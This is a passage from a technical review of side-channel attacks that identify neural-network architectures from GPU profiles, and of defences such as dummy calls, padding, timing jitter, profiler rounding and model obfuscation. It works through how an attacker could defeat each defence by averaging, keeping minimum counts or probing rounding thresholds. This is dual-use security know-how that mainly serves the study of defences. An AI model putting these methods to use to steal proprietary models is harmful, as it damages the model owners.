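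A comparison with the 2023 paper is more troubling. Its GPU test has no impossible entries, and the two figures in each pair that is impossible in 2026 were equal in 2023, at 27.8% in one pair and 75.0% in the other. All 42 figures in the new GPU table are within 1.5 points of the old ones, and the main test shows the same unexplained agreement, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

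### Retraining for each environment

Patwari and colleagues tested retraining rather than transfer. They call an attack portable if the same procedure succeeds on a new platform, and they repeated theirs on two other shared-memory boards, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson TX2. On each board they recorded new traces of the same networks and trained a new classifier to name the family. The table gives the accuracy on variants that were in the training data:

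| Readings used | Xavier NX | TX2 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, GPU load and CPU load | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Memory only | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| GPU load only | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| CPU load only | 83.2% | 90.8% |

These scores are close to those from the original Jetson Nano. The three boards have GPUs from three generations (Maxwell, Pascal and Volta), so the evidence for retraining covers more varied hardware than the evidence for transfer between Turing cards. But the retraining evidence comes from whole-device readings, so little can be inferred from it about kernel names.

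The networks ran faster on the new boards, so Patwari and colleagues shortened the window from 8 seconds to 4.5. The NX also has only two processor cores active in its default mode, compared with four on the Nano, so a classifier built for four CPU readings couldn't use that board's traces.

With memory readings alone, the classifier also made different mistakes on the two devices. It mostly mistook unfamiliar DenseNets for AlexNet or Inception on the Nano, but for ResNets on the NX, where the DenseNet and ResNet memory curves look alike. A classifier trained on the Nano might therefore do badly on the NX, but nobody has tested this. TEXAS, the attack based on delays between programs on a shared GPU, also needed a new classifier for each GPU model.

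For TensorFlow, Patwari and colleagues again collected new traces on the Nano and trained a separate classifier. The training set covered only four families: DenseNet, MobileNet, ResNet and Inception. VGG16, VGG19 and the two larger ResNets ran out of memory. The classifier scored 99.1% on familiar variants and 94.0% on a second set meant to contain unfamiliar ones. The paper lists DenseNet201 and MobileNet as the second set, but it also lists DenseNet201 in the training data. If that isn't a misprint, MobileNet was the only unfamiliar network. Accuracy on it would then be 88%, assuming that the two networks had equal shares of the set and that the classifier always recognised DenseNet201.

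Retraining takes an attacker little effort. Profiling 60 networks once on each of ten GPU models, with three software versions per GPU, would produce 1,800 profiles. At InferNet's 45 to 120 seconds per profile, collecting them would take 22.5 to 60 hours, and the attacker could rent any GPUs they don't own.

Someone who holds the victim's program may not even need that, because they can run it on the same GPU they used for the candidates, which removes the hardware difference. They can't choose the framework or library versions packed into the program, but they can usually tell from the kernel names whether it uses PyTorch or TensorFlow. Poor transfer is a bigger problem for an attacker who can observe the model only on the victim's machine. Even there, any user can normally look up the GPU type and driver version, then profile the candidates on a matching system elsewhere.

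## Defences that change the profile

An attacker can deal with an unfamiliar GPU or framework by profiling the candidates again under matching conditions. This also works against many defences. If a developer adds noise to the profile or disguises the network, the attacker can profile candidates with the same noise or disguise. Few published tests of defences include an attacker who does this.

Anwar and colleagues propose dummy computation, randomised kernel scheduling and less precise profilers, along with tighter access to profiling tools. They report no experiment on any of them. Other groups have built tools for model obfuscation, which changes a network so that it gives the same answers but runs differently on the GPU. None of these groups tested its tool against a classifier of aggregate profiles, so the table is based on how each measure works:

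| Measure | Call counts | Time per call | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy computation | Rise | Changes if dummy calls are shorter or longer than real ones | Extra GPU work |
| Random kernel order | Stay the same | Barely changes | Small, if only independent kernels move |
| Timing jitter | Stay the same | Rises if the delay falls inside kernels | Slower answers |
| Model obfuscation | Change | Changes | Latency budgets of 2% to 60% in published tests |
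| Less precise profiler | Lose digits | Loses digits | Less useful profiles for developers |

### Dummy calls and averaging

GoogLeNet makes 57 batch-normalisation calls per inference. Suppose its developer adds a random number of dummy calls to each inference, with every whole number from 0 to 20 equally likely. The mean count rises to 67, and the standard deviation is

√((21² − 1)/12) ≈ 6.1.

After one inference, the attacker sees between 57 and 77 calls. ResNet50 has 53 batch normalisations, so with the same noise it would show between 53 and 73. One inference is therefore often not enough to tell the two apart. But a profile adds up the calls from many inferences, and the noise shrinks relative to the total:

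| Inferences | Mean total, GoogLeNet | Mean total, ResNet50 | Standard error per inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 63 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 670 | 630 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 6,700 | 6,300 | 0.6 |

An attacker who knows the scheme can subtract 10 from the average, which gives 57, give or take 0.6, after 100 inferences. If they only had to choose between these two networks, they would be wrong about 15% of the time after ten inferences and less than 0.1% of the time after 100. An attacker who has the executable can run as many inferences as they like.

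Even without knowing the average number of dummy calls, an attacker can profile single inferences separately and keep the lowest count. Each inference has a 1 in 21 chance of containing no dummy calls, so 100 profiles have a more than 99% chance of including the true count of 57.

The noise also has to be large compared with the differences it is meant to hide. ResNet101 has 104 batch normalisations, so its profile would always contain at least 104 calls. ResNet50's profile would contain at most 73, so a single inference would be enough to tell them apart.

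Anwar and colleagues advise developers to vary the dummy work between runs so that attackers can't find it by comparing profiles. But this variation also lets an attacker average out the dummy work over repeated runs. A developer could instead fix the number of dummy calls when building the program. The attacker would see the same inflated count in every run, so averaging wouldn't help. They could still check that count against other lines of the profile, such as the convolution counts and the number of memory copies, unless the developer disguised those too.

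Times are harder to disguise than counts. InferNet's two highest-ranked features are the total and average time of one matrix multiplication kernel, which RoBERTa calls 72 times per inference at an average of 236 microseconds. Eight almost empty dummy calls would lower the average by 10% with very little overhead, but they would barely change the total and would show up in the column for the shortest call. The developer could raise the average by 10% by adding eight calls that each take twice the current average, but the GPU would then spend 22% more time in this kernel. Anwar and colleagues also warn that changing average times can add a lot of overhead.

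### Padding networks to the same counts

Padding removes a difference between profiles instead of adding noise to it. If ResNet50's developer adds exactly four dummy batch normalisations to every inference, the profile shows 57 batch normalisation calls per inference, the same as GoogLeNet's, and no number of repeated measurements will separate the two networks by this count.

The networks use different convolutions, so the rest of the profile would still distinguish them. Padding is more realistic for variants of one family that launch mostly the same kernels. To make ResNet50 look like ResNet101, a developer would have to add 51 convolutions and 51 batch normalisations with matching times, and load extra weight arrays to match the memory copies. This would double the multiply-adds per image.

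A company that serves several variants could pad them all to match the largest. If this made their profiles identical, an attacker would still learn the model family but could only guess the variant. The company would also lose the speed that makes the smaller variants attractive.

### Random order and timing jitter

Attacks that reconstruct a network layer by layer depend on the order of its kernels, so shuffling that order can mislead them. An aggregate profile doesn't record order. If GoogLeNet's 57 batch normalisations run in a different sequence, the count is still 57 and the total, average, minimum and maximum times stay almost the same, so a classifier trained on aggregate profiles would receive nearly the same input.

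Dependencies between layers also limit how much a developer can shuffle. The four branches of a GoogLeNet module are independent, so they can run in any order, but each layer within a branch needs the output of the previous one.

Hiding the order of GPU kernels completely wouldn't hide their counts. *CloakLM* (2026) describes a defence that scrambles the layout of a language model's weights in GPU memory so that an attacker can't reassemble them. According to the paper, kernel launches reveal little about layer order in modern serving software, because CUDA graphs replay a recorded sequence of kernels. But if a profiler lists the kernels inside a graph separately, an attacker can still count them.

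Anwar and colleagues also suggest inserting small random delays. A delay between two kernels only lengthens the idle gap between them, which an aggregate profile's kernel lines don't include. A delay changes the average kernel times only if it occurs while a kernel is running, for example because another kernel is competing for the same memory.

Random delays average out over many kernel calls. GoogLeNet's most frequent convolution kernel ran 370 times in ten inferences on the Quadro, at an average of about 34.6 microseconds. If every call took an extra 0 to 20 microseconds at random, the average would rise to about 44.6 microseconds, with a standard error of 0.3 microseconds. The attacker could subtract the expected delay of 10 microseconds, and the count would still be 370. The delays would make this kernel 29% slower and provide very little protection.

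Jitter might work better against an attacker who doesn't know about it, because it makes the victim appear to run on a slower GPU. InferNet's accuracy fell to 75% or less when the GPU changed. An attacker who knew about the jitter could probably recover most of the lost accuracy by profiling the candidates with the same jitter. Noise hasn't been very effective against DeepSniffer either, although that attack uses time-series traces. *DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepSniffer's success rate stayed the same with 30% noise in the amplitude of the traces.

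### Background load on a Jetson Nano

Patwari and colleagues tested their classifier on whole-device readings taken while another program was running. The classifier normally identified the network's family 99% of the time. Accuracy fell to 86.4% when a background program was encrypting and decrypting 10 megabytes of data, and to 16.9% when it was processing 100 megabytes. Guessing among the eight families would give 12.5%.

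This defence may be weaker than it looks, because they tested it against an already trained classifier whose training data didn't include the disturbance. An attacker who expected the encryption could record training traces with the same program running. This kind of preparation made a large difference in the attack by Kim and colleagues, which times turns on a shared GPU.

A deliberate background load would also compete with the network for the Jetson's processor cores and memory. It would do little against InferNet, because a profiler attached to the victim's program counts only that program's kernels. Encryption running in a separate program wouldn't change those counts.

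### Rounding the profiler's output

Anwar and colleagues suggest making profiles less precise by truncating either the times or the counts. This adds no GPU overhead, but it makes profiles less useful to developers trying to speed up their programs.

Rounding counts to the nearest hundred would achieve little. After 1,000 inferences, GoogLeNet has made 57,000 batch-normalisation calls and ResNet50 53,000, and rounding changes neither number. Rounding to one significant figure sounds much stricter, but an attacker who controls the number of inferences can get around it too. Suppose the candidates make 56, 57 or 58 calls per inference:

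| True calls per inference | Rounded total after 164 inferences | Rounded total after 167 inferences |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 57 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| 58 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Two profiles are enough to identify the exact count because each candidate crosses the rounding boundary of 9,500 after a different number of inferences.

Even if the profiler printed no numbers, it would still print kernel names. In InferNet's main test, these and the other line names were enough to identify about half of the profiles. Rounding also works only where the operator controls the profiling software, because a customer who runs a shipped program on their own machine can choose a profiler that doesn't round.

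*Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) tested a similar defence on whole-device readings, using an ordinary computer rather than vehicle hardware. With temperature, clock frequency and GPU readings combined, a classifier recognised workloads with an F1 score of 0.958, compared with 0.125 for guessing. Adding noise to the temperature readings had no clear effect, because the classifier could still use the others. Removing the GPU power reading lowered the score to 0.842. Clock frequency alone gave a score of 0.787, so an operator who degrades just one reading can expect only modest protection.

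### Obfuscating the network

*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) instead changes the network itself. For example, the tool can replace a convolution that has 128 filters with two convolutions of 64 filters each and join their outputs. The network gives the same answers, but the GPU runs an extra convolution. The tool can also insert an identity layer, which passes its input on unchanged, or a layer of zeros, whose output is added in the next step without changing the result. It can also stop the compiler from fusing several operations into one kernel.

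Li and colleagues measured the cost of these changes on single convolutions:

| Change | Extra operations | Extra time for that convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Split in two | 1 convolution, 1 joining step | 21–27% |
| Split in four | 3 convolutions, 1 joining step | 38–49% |
| Prevent fusion | 1 ReLU, 1 batch normalisation | 14–15% |
| Insert an identity layer | 1 convolution of 1×1 | 39–89% |
| Insert a layer of zeros | 1 convolution | 70–130% |

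These changes would alter the counts in an aggregate profile. For example, splitting ten of GoogLeNet's 57 convolutions into four each would raise the total to 87. The changes are the same for every inference, so an attacker couldn't remove their effect by averaging many profiles.

Four other changes disguise layer sizes: widening layers, enlarging filters, adding arrays of zeros, and changing how a kernel divides its work into tiles. In one test, after the changes, the attacker's model estimated 207 input and 93 output channels for a convolution that had 64 and 128. That layer took 2% longer to run.

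Disguising every layer would be too slow, so NeurObfuscator searches for a good combination within a latency budget. It starts with 16 random sets of changes, runs each one and keeps the better half. It then combines and alters these to make new sets, and the results stop improving after about 20 rounds. Sets score well if they confuse the attacker and stay close to the budget. The measure of confusion is the layer error rate,

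edits needed to turn the predicted layer sequence into the true one ÷ number of true layers.

The rate can exceed 1 when the attacker predicts many layers that don't exist. With a 2% latency budget, the rate for ResNet18 was 2.44, or 44 edits for 18 layers.

The attacker in this test had precise traces from NVIDIA's Nsight Compute profiler and made almost no errors on undisguised networks. But Li and colleagues trained its models on random, unobfuscated networks and report no retraining on disguised ones. They also used the same models to guide the search and to grade the result, so they selected changes that confused these particular models. Another attacker might be harder to fool.

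The budget suggests that the attacker misread many layers that the tool hadn't changed. If ResNet18's layers take roughly equal time, 2% of the total is about 36% of one layer's time, which isn't quite enough to split a single convolution in four. The tool therefore seems unlikely to have introduced 44 real differences within that budget. A retrained attacker might recover an architecture much closer to the original.

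Li and colleagues also tested whether ordinary compilation adds useful randomness. They tuned one convolution with the TVM compiler using 200, 400 and 800 trials and got the same result each time, so developers can't rely on compilation alone to vary the profile.

### Reversing the disguise

*NeuroUnlock* (2022), by Ahmadi, Alrahis and others who later wrote *DNN-Alias*, presents an attack on this kind of obfuscation. The attacker extracts the disguised layer sequence from a trace, then tries to undo the changes with a machine-learning model that has learned how the tool alters networks. Adversarial attacks that used the recovered architecture succeeded 75% of the time.

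DNN-Alias is designed to resist both steps. It makes changes similar to NeurObfuscator's, but searches for a combination that makes a network's layers resemble each other in running time and memory use. In ResNet-20, a small ResNet for CIFAR-10 images, it reduced the standard deviation of the layers' running times by 32%. The search doesn't depend on any particular attacker, which avoids one weakness of the NeurObfuscator test.

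Ahmadi and colleagues tested DNN-Alias on an RTX 2080 Ti against an attack like DeepSniffer. On four standard networks without protection, the attack's average layer error rate was 0.05. DNN-Alias raised it to 1.7 at a latency budget of 20% and to 1.96 at 60%. For NeurObfuscator, Ahmadi and colleagues report an average rate of 0.62 on randomly generated networks, far below the 2.44 that Li and colleagues reported for ResNet18. These two figures aren't directly comparable because the networks and attack models differ, but they show how much the result depends on the test.

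DNN-Alias's disguised networks differed from the originals by an average layer error rate of only 0.1, which weakens the case for the defence. An attacker who could read the disguised sequence perfectly would therefore be nearly right without undoing the disguise. Most of the protection comes from the attack model misreading unfamiliar traces, and Ahmadi and colleagues don't report retraining that model on disguised networks.

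The DNN-Alias paper tests the defence against NeuroUnlock, which tries to reverse the obfuscation. NeuroUnlock's error rate was 0.9 against DNN-Alias and 0.31 against NeurObfuscator, so DNN-Alias was clearly harder to reverse. But the paper treats only rates above 1 as secure, so the 0.9 in its results section fails. Its introduction gives 1.1 for the same test, which would pass.

The adversarial attacks give a more practical measure of what the disguise is worth. The victim was VGG-11, and the attacker created adversarial examples on substitute networks chosen in different ways:

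| Substitute network | Success against VGG-11 |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the unprotected network | 98% |
| Extracted from the disguised network | 0.2% |
| Extracted, then corrected with NeuroUnlock | 51% |
| Public GoogLeNet | 14% |
| Public Inception-V3 | 48% |
| Public ResNet-34 | 88% |

Hiding the architecture gave little protection in this test against an attacker who can query the victim. Ahmadi and colleagues argue that the attacker wouldn't know which public family to choose, but an attacker with query access can try several, and ResNet-34 worked almost as well as the correct architecture.

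DNN-Alias would also leave plenty of information in an aggregate profile. It makes the layers within a network similar to each other, but two networks can still differ. If every kernel call took 40 microseconds, a network with 60 calls would still be easy to distinguish from one with 110.

### When the attacker extracts the disguise correctly

Zhou, Ren and Xu (2022), in *ObfuNAS*, question whether obfuscation should aim for a large architectural difference, because a thief who extracts the obfuscated architecture can train it from scratch and may get a better model than the original. In one of their examples, the original network reaches 77.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and an obfuscated version reaches 93.02%.

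ObfuNAS searches for disguises that make a network hard to train. The developer keeps the original weights and sets the added parts so that they have no effect, but a thief has to train the whole disguised network. For example, the developer can add a shortcut between layers and multiply it by zero. The thief doesn't know about the zero and trains with the shortcut active.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker extracts the disguised architecture perfectly, so retraining the side-channel classifier wouldn't give this attacker any advantage. They ran no side-channel attack. Instead, they used collections of image networks to find or predict how accurate each disguise would be after training. These are some of the results without a limit on extra computation:

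| Network | Original accuracy | Thief's accuracy | Extra arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaNet A0 | 77.78% | 77.41% | 31% |
| AlphaNet A2 | 79.09% | 79.25% | 31% |
| NAS-Bench-101, first network | 84.61% | 82.65% | 0% |
| NAS-Bench-101, second network | 89.63% | 87.02% | 14% |
| NAS-Bench-301, first network | 92.86% | 91.74% | 50% |
| NAS-Bench-301, fourth network | 94.69% | 93.68% | 20% |

The paper's headline result, a loss of 2.6 percentage points for 14% more arithmetic, comes from the second NAS-Bench-101 network. The method barely affected the AlphaNets, and on NAS-Bench-301 the thief lost only about one point while the developer's network needed 20% to 50% more arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues argue that even one point matters in the search for better architectures, but it may not matter to a thief who wants a cheap copy of a working product.

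The paper counts the shortcuts as adding no arithmetic, but a GPU may still need extra kernel calls to scale and add them, which would take some time and appear in an aggregate profile. An attacker who knew about ObfuNAS could look for the calls and remove the shortcuts. The method also gives little protection to a company that uses a public network such as ResNet50, because an attacker who recognises the family can download the original.

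### Attackers who retrain

An attacker could adapt InferNet to obfuscated models by applying the defender's obfuscation tool to the candidate networks. The code for NeurObfuscator and ObfuNAS is public. At InferNet's speed, profiling ten obfuscated versions of each of 60 networks would take less than a day. Creating those versions could take much longer, since a full DNN-Alias search tries about 320 versions of each network. The attacker might save time by applying random combinations of changes instead of running a full search.

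Each search starts from random choices, so the attacker probably wouldn't reproduce the victim's exact disguise. The classifier would have to recognise a network from other disguised versions of it, which is harder than matching near-identical profiles. The most important open question about these tools is how much accuracy the classifier would regain.

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) tests a defence against an attacker who adapts to it, a kind of test that is missing for aggregate profiles. The attacker uses power measurements from FPGAs (chips with reconfigurable circuits) to infer information about a network's input images. The defence alters the inputs according to a fixed public rule. At the strongest setting, an attacker who applied the same rule to the training data regained accuracy on all five networks. On the image transformer ViT-L/16,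 accuracy rose from 45.5% to 56.5%. At the two weaker settings, the defence barely affected even an attacker who hadn't retrained. The paper concludes that a fixed public rule is "obfuscation rather than a robust defense".

A defence that alters the profile in a secret, changing way might work better, but recent papers on protecting models tend to leave the side-channel question open. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) studies language models whose computation is split between a protected part of the processor and an untrusted GPU. It excludes hardware side channels and leaves attacks adapted to the defence for future work.

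*MirageNet* (2026) also protects models on such devices, but assumes that the attacker knows the architecture's family, has similar public models and understands the obfuscation method. It tries to keep the weights secret by disguising them on the GPU and storing the information needed to undo the disguise in the protected part of the processor. If a company fine-tunes a public network, these assumptions are more realistic than a secret architecture, because an attacker can download the public network but not the fine-tuned weights.
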